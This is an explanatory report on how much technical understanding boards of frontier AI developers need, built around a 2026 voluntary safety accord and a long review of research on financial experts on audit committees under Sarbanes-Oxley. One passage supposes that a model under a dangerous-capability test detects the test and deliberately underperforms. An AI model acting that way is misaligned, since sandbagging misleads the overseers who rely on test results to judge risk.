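# How much technical understanding should be required of the boards of frontier AI developers?

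## What boards do, and what a requirement of technical understanding could mean

A company's board of directors hires its chief executive, approves its largest decisions and oversees its risks. At a frontier AI developer, which trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, those risks include what the models themselves might do. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact named after the Trump administration's term for AI. It calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the committee's tasks, which are to oversee and hear from the teams that run the safety controls and the internal and external auditors who check them, and to make sure that the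 company fixes the problems they find. The list includes no qualifications for the members. No law requires the companies to keep this promise, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). This leaves open what committee members must understand to do this work, and whether the law should require them to understand it.

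### Boards, committees and managers

Delaware law governs the internal affairs of many large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, full-time managers run the business under the board's direction. Directors, most of whom have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year to supervise the managers.

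*Expert Directors* (Nili and Shapira, 2023) divides directors' work into monitoring and providing resources. As monitors, directors hire and fire managers, set their pay and take part in decisions such as mergers, to keep managers from serving themselves at the shareholders' expense. The resources they provide are advice, contacts and a good reputation. A safety committee, meaning any board committee that oversees the risks of the company's AI models, mainly monitors. Its members decide whether the managers' account of the risks is good enough to rely on, and what must happen if it is not. They do not train the models, or design or run the tests.

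Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, and Delaware law lets them delegate almost all of their authority to these committees, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains. The best-known example is the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, internal controls and outside auditor. Stock exchange rules have helped fill the most important committees with independent directors, who are not employees and have no material tie to the company or its managers. Independence matters because a director whose salary or consulting contract depends on the chief executive has a motive to stay quiet. All directors owe the company duties of loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, but independence is supposed to make those duties easier to keep.

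Independent directors also depend on insiders for information about the company. Managers choose what to measure, which results reach the board and how to word them. Financial reporting eases this problem with an outside auditor who reports to the audit committee, and the Accord copies that arrangement for AI safety. But an auditor's report is of limited use to directors who cannot tell whether the auditor examined the right thing. Nili and Shapira consider the long argument over independence practically settled in its favor. They note that almost all large companies have mostly outside directors, and that such boards can still be ineffective. They cite research by Karen Schnatterly and colleagues, who found that companies perform worse when their directors' expertise does not match the companies' risks.

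### Three levels of understanding

"Understanding" can mean very different amounts of knowledge, as examples from accounting show. Suppose a company's annual sales rise from $100 million to $120 million while its receivables, the money customers still owe it, double from $20 million to $40 million.

*Technical literacy* is enough knowledge to follow a report and ask what its main terms and numbers mean. In finance, a literate director knows that receivables are not cash, notices when they have doubled and asks why.

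*Working technical knowledge* is enough to see what a test leaves out and to judge whether management's reply answers the question. A director at this level calculates that receivables have risen from 73 days of sales to about 122, and begins to suspect that the company is booking sales too early. The finance chief replies that the auditor confirmed every large invoice. The director recognizes that this does not rule out early booking, because a side letter can allow the customer to return the goods even when the invoice is genuine.

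*Technical expertise* is the ability, gained by doing the work, to assess methods and evidence without relying on management's explanation. A former auditor could read the contracts, decide whether the sales belonged in that year's accounts, and judge whether the company's auditor had tested enough of them.

The same levels of understanding apply in AI safety. A board might read a report on how often a model failed to complete a dangerous hacking task. Literacy is enough to ask what counted as an attempt. A director needs working technical knowledge to ask whether the testers gave the model the tools and number of tries that a real attacker would have, and to notice when the reply doesn't answer the question. An expert could read the logs and judge whether the model failed because it lacked the ability, because the test was faulty, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

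### The choices inside a requirement

A rule that "the committee must have AI expertise" would leave most of the important decisions open, beginning with whose knowledge counts. The rule could apply to every director, a majority of the committee or a single member, or it could let the committee hire an adviser. The more directors it covers, the less expertise it can realistically require of each, because experts who are also capable directors are scarce. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024, published version) describes one cybersecurity expert who joined six boards between 2019 and 2023. It also describes a new director of the restaurant chain Chipotle whom the company credited with four skills, including cybersecurity, when the average director there had more than seven. These examples show what companies give up, in a director's time or breadth, when they all look for the same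 rare qualification, but they don't show that either director did poorly.

Advisers are easier to find than directors, but Shapira and Nili see advantages in having the expert on the board. A director can return to the subject at every meeting, even after an adviser's contract would have ended. Overconfident managers are also unlikely to seek outside advice that might prove them wrong, and they cannot avoid a director so easily. These are good arguments against an adviser whom managers choose and consult when they please, but weaker ones against an adviser whom the committee itself appoints for several years.

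A rule could also let candidates prove their understanding in different ways: it can accept experience, set an examination or leave the decision to a regulator. Experience is easy to check but is only a rough sign of knowledge, especially in a field that changes every few months. An examination tests knowledge directly and is better suited to testing literacy than expertise. A regulator can assess a candidate as a whole if it has staff who know the field.

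Where no rule settles the matter, companies vouch for their own directors. Many publish a skills matrix, a table that ticks off what each director knows. Among the large and small American companies that Shapira and Nili studied, 14% published one in 2016 and 66% did in 2022. The ticks are not very reliable. JPMorgan listed its director James Crown as having technology expertise, but General Dynamics, where he was also a director, did not. A search consultant admitted to Shapira and Nili that some companies fill the cybersecurity box more for show than for substance. They warn of "board washing", in which a company advertises its directors' expertise and changes nothing else. Board washing would be easy in AI safety because the field has no equivalent of the accountant's licence.

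Finally, a requirement needs a means of enforcement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 relies on disclosure, requiring companies to tell investors whether their audit committee has a financial expert. A licensing system would go further by letting a regulator refuse an unqualified director or stop the company from operating. A legal settlement can also impose requirements on a single company. After two crashes of its 737 Max airliner, Boeing settled a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf. It agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. Liability works less directly. It prescribes no qualification, but it gives directors a reason to learn about dangers they could be sued for ignoring.

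### Four ways in which knowledge can change oversight

Technical knowledge can help a director get information. A director who knows which tests a company should have run can ask for one that is missing from the board papers. One of Shapira and Nili's interviewees said that expert directors can assess a situation for themselves without depending on managers' slides. Other directors tend to hear of a problem only after it has happened.

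The next task is interpretation, where good intentions are a poor substitute for expertise. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that even motivated directors often slip into merely symbolic oversight when they lack expertise. The researchers conducted 38 interviews with directors and the specialists who support them. They also examined 1,000 American public companies and found that fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity experience.

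Technical knowledge can help a director see the flaw in an answer, but it helps less with speaking up about it. The University of Groningen's *A critical stance may seriously harm a director's social status* (2020) describes research on 40 chief executives and 206 directors, in which directors who disagreed with the chief executive risked losing standing among their colleagues and, with it, job satisfaction. Challenging managers also doesn't always require expertise. In a summary of research on bank boards, IESE Business School notes that directors from other professions may want fuller explanations than bankers do before they agree to a decision. An outsider who is willing to admit confusion can make managers explain their reasoning.

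The remaining effect can make oversight worse, because the other directors may defer to the expert. Shapira and Nili call this authority bias. The argument is that once a board has a cybersecurity expert, the other directors stop reading up on the subject and asking sceptical questions about it. Their interviewees raised this concern without prompting. They also cite a management professor's explanation of what went wrong at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. According to the professor, the board included many financially sophisticated people and the other directors seem to have relied on them, though this is one person's interpretation of a single case.

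*Who's the Boss at the Top?* (Veltrop, Molleman and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence, from a study in which directors in the Netherlands rated one another. Financial experts had higher status, and their colleagues were more likely to conform to them. Experts in the organisation's own field, such as a medical specialist on a hospital's board, gained no such status. According to the University of Groningen's *Financial experts run the show on a board of directors* (2017), some financially strong directors left the meeting when the board discussed the organisation's sector. The colleagues of an AI specialist on a safety committee might therefore accept whatever the specialist says, as Shapira and Nili's interviewees fear, or might listen politely and return to the finances. A committee is better placed to avoid both outcomes if its other members are at least technically literate.

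Deference to experts does the most harm when they all make the same mistake. In *When experts become liabilities*, summarised in LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016), Almandoz and Tilcsik studied local American banks and the share of directors whose main career had been in banking. Across 1,307 banks between 1996 and 2012, that share was not clearly related to survival. Among banks that faced great uncertainty, for instance because they were growing fast or lending in unusual markets, those with a higher share of bankers were more likely to fail. Almandoz and Tilcsik attribute this to experts' fixed habits of thought and overconfidence, and to colleagues who do not contradict them. Frontier AI developers also grow fast in uncertain conditions, so the finding is relevant to them. But it concerns boards with many experts, since most of the banks had at least two bankers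 among about ten directors. Almandoz and Tilcsik advise balancing experts with people from other fields rather than avoiding them.

Directors who cannot judge a subject will defer to somebody, and an independent expert seems a better choice than the managers whom the board is supposed to check. Shapira and Nili answer that directors trust a fellow director more readily than an officer or a consultant, so their bias toward deferring may grow stronger once the expert has a seat. Even if they are right, strong deference to a sound and independent expert could still produce better oversight than weak deference to management, so a good deal depends on how independent the expert is.

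Shapira and Nili assume that demand for specialists will not weaken independence, because enough candidates owe nothing to any particular company's managers. They cite the legal scholar Lawrence Cunningham, who argues that independence and expertise conflict when the expertise comes from being an insider, but not when it is knowledge of a discipline. AI is a difficult case because much of the practical knowledge of frontier models comes from work inside a few companies. People who have it may own shares in those companies, have close friends there or hope to work for one of them again. They can pass every formal test of independence and still share the industry's view of which risks matter. Academics and government evaluators have fewer such ties, but usually less experience of how a developer works day to day. *Expertise, Structure, and Reputation of Corporate Boards* (2012), a theoretical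 paper, concludes that the wish to look expert can shift power from the board to the manager.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical studies compare many companies with and without expert directors. They can show whether expertise is associated with, say, fewer restatements (corrections to published accounts), but it is harder to show that expertise is the cause. Careful companies may be more likely to recruit experts, which would make experts seem more effective than they are. Companies may also recruit experts after a scandal, which would make them seem less effective. Such studies also lack data on what happens inside the boardroom, so they rarely show whether an expert asked better questions or only read the papers more closely.

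Natural experiments help researchers identify cause. When a new rule forces some companies to change their boards while others already comply, researchers can compare the two groups before and after. This estimates the rule's overall effect, including at companies that comply only in form. Legislators need that estimate, but it is different from the effect of directors' knowledge.

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to receive training or information, then observe whether they find an error or press for an answer. These experiments isolate interpretation and challenge better than any other method. However, participants do not risk offending a chief executive or have to work with the same colleagues afterwards.

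Interviews and peer ratings are the best source on deference, since board minutes seldom record who kept quiet and why. But directors have an interest in describing themselves as vigilant, and may not notice when they are deferring to someone else.

Court decisions and accident inquiries draw on minutes, emails and testimony, and can show what reached a board and what its members asked. But because they start from a disaster, they leave out boards that knew just as little and had no accident. They can therefore show how ignorance contributed to a failure, but not how often it leads to one. Many court decisions about directors also come before any trial, when the judge takes the shareholders' allegations as true. The 2021 Boeing ruling, for example, allowed the suit to go ahead, and the defendants settled shortly afterwards.

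## Financial experts and audit outcomes: the statistical studies

Corporate accounting has the longest statistical record of what happens when a board committee includes a specialist. Researchers have used disclosures required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and directors' published biographies to compare companies with and without a financial expert on the audit committee. Their conclusions differ, partly because they disagree about who counts as an expert, as did the people who wrote the disclosure rule.

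### Who counts as a financial expert

The idea of requiring financial expertise on audit committees predates the scandals that led to it becoming law. Szerwo (2017), in *Audit Committee Expertise*, traces it to a 1999 panel formed by two market bodies and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The panel wanted every member of an audit committee to be financially literate and at least one to have accounting or related financial management expertise. The stock exchanges wrote loose versions of this into their own rules. Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2006), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, reproduce the New York Stock Exchange's rule, which lets each board decide what literacy and expertise mean and gives new members a reasonable time to become literate.

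Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting failures at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 407 of the Act is a disclose-or-explain rule. A company may have no financial expert on its audit committee, but it must disclose whether it has at least one, "and if not, the reasons therefor" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7265*). Congress left the definition of a financial expert to the SEC, but told it to consider whether a person had learned the relevant skills as an accountant, auditor or finance chief, or in a similar job.

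A company without a financial expert on its audit committee could comply with the SEC's rule by publishing a paragraph to explain why. *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Disclosure of Audit Committee Financial Experts* (Best, Carlson and colleagues, 2003), a law firm's note to clients, suggested saying that the committee's members were fully qualified and could hire advisers whenever they wished. The lawyers doubted that having to disclose the absence of an expert would push companies to find one. Szerwo nevertheless found that accounting experts, meaning people who have worked as accountants, auditors or finance chiefs, rose from 19.5% of audit committee members in 2002 to 36.7% in 2014.

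In October 2002 the SEC proposed a definition close to the wording of the Act. It received more than 200 letters on this and related proposals, and more of them discussed the definition than any other topic (SEC 2003, *Disclosure Required by Sections 406 and 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*). Most commenters who discussed the definition thought it was too narrow. The final rule still requires one person to have all five attributes, but it made three of them easier to meet.

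| Subject | Proposed, October 2002 | Final, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding | Understanding |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Experience applying the principles to items comparable to the company's own | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
| Work on financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing comparable statements | Experience preparing, auditing, analyzing or evaluating statements of comparable complexity, or actively supervising people who do |
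| Internal controls over financial reporting | Experience | Understanding |
| What an audit committee does | Understanding | Understanding |

The critics argued that small companies would struggle to recruit anyone who met the first version, and that a committee can oversee accountants without being able to do their work. They also pointed to industries such as insurance, where the only people with comparable experience might have ties to a competitor. The SEC accepted much of this. It reasoned that investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts read accounts closely and sceptically for a living, and so would question managers well. It rejected the suggestion that several members could together count as one expert, because the Act refers to "at least 1 member". It also wanted the expertise to come from experience, not education alone.

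Supervisory experience was the broadest way to qualify as a financial expert. The SEC wrote that a supervisor must take part in resolving accounting questions and that a chief executive "should not be presumed to qualify", but it left each decision to the company's own board. Carcello and colleagues studied the experts named by a sample of companies in 2003, the first year of disclosure. Of the 157 who had no accounting background, 129 were current or former senior executives, such as chief executives and presidents. The label therefore covers both retired auditors who could rework the accounts themselves and executives who had mostly relied on a finance chief. This variety is a problem for investors who read the disclosures, but it lets researchers compare different kinds of knowledge.

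### What the studies measure

Researchers can't observe good oversight directly, so they look for signs of it. The clearest is a restatement, which is close to an admission of error and which investors treat as serious. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, working paper 2003, journal article 2005) found that shares fell by 5.6% relative to the market in the three days around the announcement. But restatements miss errors that nobody finds. A vigilant audit committee might also insist on a correction that a less careful one would have let pass, which would make the better committee look worse. Some researchers count only irregularities, cases in which regulators or shareholders allege deliberate misstatement. This excludes honest mistakes, but regulators have the staff to pursue only some of the frauds they suspect.

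Restatements are rare, so many studies use abnormal accruals, which researchers can calculate for almost any company in any year. Accruals are the gap between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. Some gap is normal, since customers pay late and machines wear out without anyone writing a check. Researchers estimate the normal gap from other companies in the same industry and treat the remainder as a possible sign that managers have adjusted the profit. The version that Carcello and colleagues use has this form, with every amount divided by the company's total assets at the start of the year:

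expected accruals = α + β₁ × (1 ÷ assets) + β₂ × (change in sales − change in receivables) + β₃ × (property and equipment)

In the previous section's example, a company's sales rose from $100 million to $120 million and its receivables from $20 million to $40 million. Suppose it began the year with $100 million of assets, including $50 million of property and equipment, and reported a profit of $12 million while its operations used $2 million of cash. Its total accruals are 12 − (−2) = $14 million, or 0.14 of its assets. Suppose the estimates for its industry are β₂ = 0.10 and β₃ = −0.06, and the first two terms are zero. Sales and receivables both grew by $20 million, so the β₂ term is zero. Expected accruals are −0.06 × 0.50 = −0.03 of assets, which mostly reflects wear on equipment. The abnormal accrual is 0.14 − (−0.03) = 0.17 of assets, or $17 million, more than the whole reported profit.

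A company could produce this number by booking sales too early, or honestly, by giving new customers longer to pay. Carcello and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the typical abnormal accrual of companies in the same industry with similar profitability. They then ignore the sign of the result, because managers sometimes hide profit in good years to use in bad ones. The measure still depends on what competitors do, so if a whole industry exaggerates its profits, the exaggeration looks normal. Badolato, Donelson and Ege, whose study is discussed below, cite research in which abnormal accruals had very little relation to proven irregularities.

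Internal-control weaknesses are gaps in a company's checks that could let a significant error through. They can show a danger before it does harm, but they enter the data only when somebody reports them, so a strict committee may again look worse than a lax one. Share-price reactions to a new director's appointment measure what investors expect the director to do. Audit fees are the most ambiguous measure, because a high fee can mean that the committee demanded a thorough audit or that the auditor charged extra for a risky client.

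### Accountants against other experts

The largest effect comes from a study of restatements before the Act. Agrawal and Chadha matched each of 159 American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not. They counted directors with no ties to the company who were qualified accountants or financial analysts, or who had worked in corporate financial management. Such a director sat on the audit committee at 15% of the restating companies and 33% of the others, and on the board at 18% and 44% respectively. The independence of the board and of the audit committee made no measurable difference.

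Agrawal and Chadha report that an expert on the audit committee lowered the probability of restatement by 0.22. This figure refers to a pair of companies of which exactly one restated, so it does not mean that 22 in every 100 companies avoided a restatement. If the two companies were alike in every respect, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that restated. If only one had an expert, its chance would fall to 28%. The odds of restating for a company with an expert were therefore about two-fifths of those for a similar company without one, which is still a large difference.

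Fraud studies from the same period had similar results. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) reports that Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) studied 44 companies that committed fraud between 1991 and 1999 and found fraud less likely where the audit committee had a financial expert. Their definition of an expert included investment bankers and senior managers with financial responsibilities, so the study cannot show whether accounting knowledge in particular made the difference.

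Investors seemed to value accounting expertise on audit committees. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees, all before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. Prices rose relative to the market when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react to other financial experts. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, a smaller study of 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, also found a positive reaction to financial experts. Most of those announcements came from small companies that chose to publicize the appointment, which a company is more likely to do when it expects investors to approve.

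Two studies of companies' accounts found the same difference between accounting experts and other financial experts. *Does the SOX definition of an accounting expert matter?* (Krishnan and Visvanathan, 2008) examined large American companies in the S&P 500 index and measured conservatism, the habit of recording likely losses sooner than likely gains. Audit committees with more financial expertise oversaw more conservative accounts only when the study defined experts as people with accounting experience.

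Carcello and colleagues compared 283 companies in 2003, of which 141 had named an accounting expert, 85 had named only experts of other kinds and 57 had none. Abnormal accruals were smaller at companies with an accounting expert, but only where governance was otherwise weak. Experts without an accounting background showed no such association as a group. Within that group, Carcello and colleagues found a weak association for the bankers, venture capitalists, lawyers and others, and none for the senior executives. They suggest that executives are too busy or expect managers to have some freedom with the numbers. They call the result for non-executives preliminary because there were few of them.

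The evidence so far favors the narrow definition that the SEC abandoned, but all of it comes from before the rule or the first year under it. Szerwo repeated the comparison for 2006 to 2014, using restatements, the quality of accruals and internal-control weaknesses. Accounting experts and other financial experts were both associated with better accruals and fewer control weaknesses, but neither group was associated with fewer restatements. Accounting experts did no better than the other financial experts, and neither did former partners of audit firms, who probably know more about accounting than anyone else on a typical board.

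Szerwo then separated the former audit partners by when each first joined the audit committee of any American public company. Only partners who first did so before the Act were associated with better results on all three measures. Szerwo concludes that the rush to appoint experts diluted their quality. The result also counts against the idea that stricter outside auditing had left accounting experts with nothing to add, since the earlier recruits still seemed to add something, including at companies that appointed them after the Act. However, the difference between the groups may partly reflect experience as a director rather than the quality of the recruits. By 2006, anyone who had first joined an audit committee before the Act had several years of practice, and companies had presumably kept the good ones.

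Pooled results are more favorable to expertise in general. Bilal, Chen and Komal (2018), in *Audit committee financial expertise and earnings quality*, combined 90 studies covering 165,529 company-years and found that expertise was associated with higher-quality reported earnings. *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management*, which combined 58 studies, found less earnings management where committees had more expertise. The association is therefore probably not a fluke of one sample. However, pooling studies cannot show that expertise causes better reporting, and any bias that most of the original studies share will also affect the pooled result.

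In *Do the educational profile, gender, and professional experience*, Bilal, Komal and colleagues found less earnings management at Chinese listed companies whose financial experts had postgraduate degrees or professional certificates. This slightly supports considering what a director has studied as well as their past job titles.

### Status, independence and industry knowledge

A director who understands the accounts must still get managers to change them. Badolato and colleagues tested whether status helps directors do this, using 29,074 company-years from 2001 to 2008. They measured status by the number of public company boards committee members sat on, the number of private company boards, and degrees from elite universities. A committee had high status if it was above the median on all three measures after subtracting the scores of the chief executive and finance chief. These measures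 are crude but can be applied to thousands of companies.

The share of experts on the committee was related to irregularities only in combination with high status. Badolato and colleagues calculate that high-status committees were between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points less likely to have an irregularity in a given year, compared with an average risk of 2.8%. They argue that managers hesitate to cheat if they expect the committee to notice and refuse to back down.

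The lower figure is less impressive because it describes a committee on which every member is an expert. It is the sum of a 2.1-point increase for high status and a 2.6-point decrease for the combination of status and expertise, and Badolato and colleagues measure expertise as the share of members who are experts. On the average committee, only about half were. With 55% experts, the same arithmetic gives a risk about 0.7 points higher for the high-status committee. This is a rough guide because the underlying model is not linear, but it suggests that status helps when nearly everyone on the committee is an expert.

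The study also contradicts the ranking of accountants above supervisors. Badolato and colleagues found that supervisory experience, such as that of a former chief executive, was associated with fewer irregularities on high-status committees, but accounting experience was not. Accountants tend to have lower status than chief executives, and the study found that committees with more accountants had lower status relative to management. Badolato and colleagues fear that the pressure to recruit experts has therefore made some committees easier to ignore. The lower status of accountants seems inconsistent with the Dutch boards in the previous section, where financial experts had higher status among their fellow directors, but status among colleagues may differ from status with a chief executive.

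Badolato and colleagues found no relation between expertise and restatements caused by error, whether or not the committee had high status. Experts ought to be most useful in catching honest mistakes, because that takes knowledge but little courage. Badolato and colleagues read the result as support for their theory, which concerns deliberate manipulation, but it weakens the hope that experts will find what everyone else has overlooked. Expertise was associated with smaller abnormal accruals in their data, especially on high-status committees. Together with Szerwo's results, this means that the later studies link experts to the softer measures but not to the most serious failures.

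Literature reviews can blur that distinction. In *Audit Committee Financial Experts*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) write that research consistently shows better financial reporting where there are experts, and they cite Badolato and colleagues among the studies that link expertise to less misconduct. But Badolato and colleagues found that link only when expertise was combined with status. Ma and colleagues conclude more cautiously that simply adding experts does not make a committee effective. They cite research by Lisic and colleagues in which the benefit of expertise shrank as the chief executive's power grew.

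Independence also seems to help. Badolato and colleagues report that Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010) studied 770 company observations from after the Act and found better accruals where committees had financial expertise. Ma and colleagues add that the association was strongest for experts who were independent, sat on few other boards and had not served long. Sitting on few other boards is nearly the opposite of what Badolato and colleagues count as status. A director with many seats may impress the chief executive more but spend less time reading the board papers.

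Carcello and colleagues also found a stronger association for accounting experts with no financial or personal ties to the company. Their comparison group was small, since the experts had such ties at only 11 companies and had none at 130. In Agrawal and Chadha's data, by contrast, the company's own finance chief sat on the audit committee at about 10% of the companies that did not restate and only 2% of those that did. That association disappeared once they took other features of the board into account, so it is weak evidence for putting insiders on the committee.

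The SEC deliberately left out knowledge of the company's industry, a different kind of expertise, because it did not want companies to have to choose between recruiting from a competitor and admitting that they had no expert. In *The Effect of Audit Committee Industry Expertise*, Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues (2014) tested whether such knowledge matters. They reasoned that accounting estimates depend on how a business works. An insurer's reserves, for instance, are hard to judge without knowing how claims develop. They measured restatements, abnormal accruals, audit fees and fees for other services from the auditor. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, members with both accounting and industry knowledge did better than members with accounting knowledge alone. The recruiting problem that concerned the SEC would be more acute for frontier AI developers because so few companies do the same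 work.

The studies disagree about whether experts are more useful on strong boards or weak ones. Carcello and colleagues linked accounting experts to smaller abnormal accruals only where governance was weak, which may mean that an accountant can substitute for other safeguards. Krishnan and Visvanathan found that accounting experts made no difference on weak boards, and DeFond and colleagues found that investors welcomed accountants mainly at well-governed companies. Differences in samples may explain some of the disagreement, since Krishnan and Visvanathan studied only very large companies. The studies also measured different outcomes, and investors' expectations of a new director are a poor guide to the quality of the company's later accounts.

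Managers who are prevented from manipulating the accounts can still raise this year's profit within the accounting rules by cutting advertising or research, which an audit committee has little authority to stop. Carcello and colleagues conclude that managers watched by an accounting expert did more of this, but their evidence is doubtful. They define abnormal spending as actual spending minus normal spending and report that it was higher where there was an accounting expert, which would ordinarily mean that managers had cut less. The worry is still reasonable, because an expert who guards against one way of raising profit gives managers a reason to try another.

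### Do experts improve companies, or do good companies attract experts?

Suppose that financial experts have no effect on restatements. There are 1,000 careful companies, of which 2% restate their accounts each year, and 1,000 careless ones, of which 6% do. Experts sit on the boards of 60% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones. Of the 900 companies with experts, 30 will restate, or 3.3%. Of the 1,100 without, 50 will restate, or 4.5%. A researcher who could not see which companies were careful would wrongly conclude that experts cut the restatement rate by about a quarter.

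Directors also choose companies. An accountant with a reputation to protect can read a company's filings before accepting a seat, and may decline if the numbers look odd. Agrawal and Chadha matched companies by size and industry, which does not correct for this. In the published version of their article, they also found that restatements were more likely where the chief executive came from the founding family. Researchers can look up family ties and control for them, but they cannot look up how well a chief executive tolerates being contradicted, which could affect both the choice of directors and the honesty of the accounts.

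Troubled companies may also recruit experts, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Krishnan and Lee in which companies at greater risk of being sued were more likely to appoint financial experts, especially if they were well governed. Agrawal and Chadha avoided the most obvious form of this problem by recording each board's membership before the restatement became public, which excluded directors hired afterwards to fix the problems.

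Researchers have used timing to test the direction of cause. Szerwo asked whether companies with better reporting in one year were more likely to appoint a former audit partner in the next, and found no sign of it. Badolato and colleagues estimated each company's risk of an irregularity and found that it did not predict whether the committee's relative status would rise or fall when members changed. Both results make self-selection less likely, but the tests can detect it only if candidates judge companies by the same published figures that researchers use, and candidates can also learn about a company privately, for example by talking to its chief executive.

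A stronger approach is to follow the same company before and after an accounting expert joins its audit committee, which removes any lasting difference between careful and careless companies. The dissertation *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality* did this and found no overall change in reporting quality. Companies with strong governance improved more than those with weak governance, and the improvement was clearest when a well-governed company appointed its first accounting expert.

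## Whether the Sarbanes-Oxley rule itself improved audits

The studies in the previous section mostly concern companies that appointed experts voluntarily, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a mandate. Some companies appoint an accountant to the audit committee because they want stricter oversight. Others do so because a rule requires it, and may ignore the new member or pick someone unlikely to object. Even if experts improved every company that wanted them, a law might not produce the same improvement in the others.

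DeFond and colleagues found that, before the Act, share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts. Garner and Hutchison (2017) found that share prices fell around the dates of the SEC's rulemaking on financial experts, especially at larger companies. Both results make sense if investors valued experts whom companies had chosen voluntarily but expected the rule to bring costs or poor appointments. The second result is less reliable because the rulemaking affected every listed company on the same dates, when other news could also have moved the whole market.

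### Comparing companies before and after a reform

Researchers often study mandates with a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares companies that a reform forces to change with companies that already comply. Suppose a new law requires every audit committee to have an expert. Of 1,000 companies, 800 already have one and the other 200 must find one. A researcher counts how many companies in each group restate their accounts in a typical year before the law and in one after it.

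| Companies | Restating before | Restating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 that had to add an expert | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| 800 that already had one | 8% | 5% | −3 points |

Someone who looked only at the 200 companies would credit the law with a fall of five percentage points. But restatements also fell by three points at the 800 companies, whose committees did not have to change. Something else must have reduced them, such as better auditing. If the 200 companies would have shared in that improvement anyway, their rate would have fallen from 12% to 9% without the law. It fell to 7%, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining two points:

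(7 − 12) − (5 − 8) = −2

This subtraction compares each group with its own past, so it removes any lasting difference between the 200 companies and the 800. It also removes the effect of events that changed both groups equally. The estimate still assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the law had never passed, which nobody can check directly. Suppose a new auditing standard arrived in the same year and helped the 200 companies more, because their accounts were worse to begin with. If the standard alone cut their rate by five points and the other companies' rate by three, the table would look the same even though the rule on experts had achieved nothing.

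The two-point difference could also be due to chance. Among 200 companies, it amounts to four restatements a year, and the number could easily vary by that much without any reform.

### What happened at companies that added an expert

Kim, Segal and colleagues (2012) used this design to study the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms in *The triangular relationship between audit committee characteristics, audit input and financial reporting*. They examined three changes to audit committees: having at least one financial expert, at least three members, and only independent members. Their data cover mostly large and medium-sized American companies before the reforms (2001 to 2003) and after them (2004 to 2006).

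Kim and colleagues started with 672 companies, of which only 33 had no expert in 2002 and had added one by 2005. Complete data existed for 26 of these. In each year, they matched each of these companies with one of similar size, profitability and complexity that had met all three requirements in both 2002 and 2005. The sample was too small to match by industry as well.

Companies that added an expert went on to restate 31% of their annual accounts from the first period and 24% of those from the second. The matched companies restated 19% and 18%. The restatement rate therefore fell by about six percentage points more at the companies that added an expert. With so few companies, a difference at least that large would appear about half the time even if the reform had no effect (p = 0.51).

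The paper's main result looks much stronger. It comes from a regression that adjusts for remaining differences between the matched companies and estimates the odds that, in a given year, the company that added an expert restated its accounts and its match did not. Those odds fell by about 70% after the reform, which Kim and colleagues report as highly significant. The result held when they left out 2003 and 2004, when many committees were still changing, and when they counted only restatements that lowered profits.

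There are good reasons to doubt that the rule improved audits. All of these tests rely on the same 26 companies. The significance calculations group the data by year, which can greatly overstate certainty when there are only six years. When Kim and colleagues compared the 26 companies with all the complying companies instead of selected matches, and allowed for the same company appearing in several years, the estimated effect shrank to about an 11% fall in the odds of restating and was no longer significant by the usual standard (p = 0.18).

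Kim and colleagues also seem to misread part of the main regression. They conclude that before the reform, companies without an expert were less likely to restate than companies with one, although the unadjusted rates were 31% for companies without an expert and 19% for those with one. The regression shows only that it was uncommon for one company in a matched pair to restate when the other did not. It does not show which of the two restated more often.

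The evidence of a change in audits is somewhat better. After adjusting for size, complexity and risk, Kim and colleagues found that audit fees rose about 28% more at companies that added an expert than at matched companies, and about 15% more than at complying companies in general. The companies that added an expert also became more likely to hire the leading auditor in their industry. Without these adjustments, average fees rose less at companies that added an expert than at their matches, though that difference could be due to chance. Higher fees are also an ambiguous sign of audit quality.

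Kim and colleagues asked whether better audits explained the fall in restatements. Among the matched companies, restatements fell regardless of whether the company had paid much more for its audit or switched to a leading auditor. They infer that the new committees caught errors themselves or deterred managers from misreporting. But in their comparison with all complying companies, restatements fell only at companies that had switched to a leading auditor, which contradicts this inference. If that result is right, the expert may have helped mainly by choosing a better auditor.

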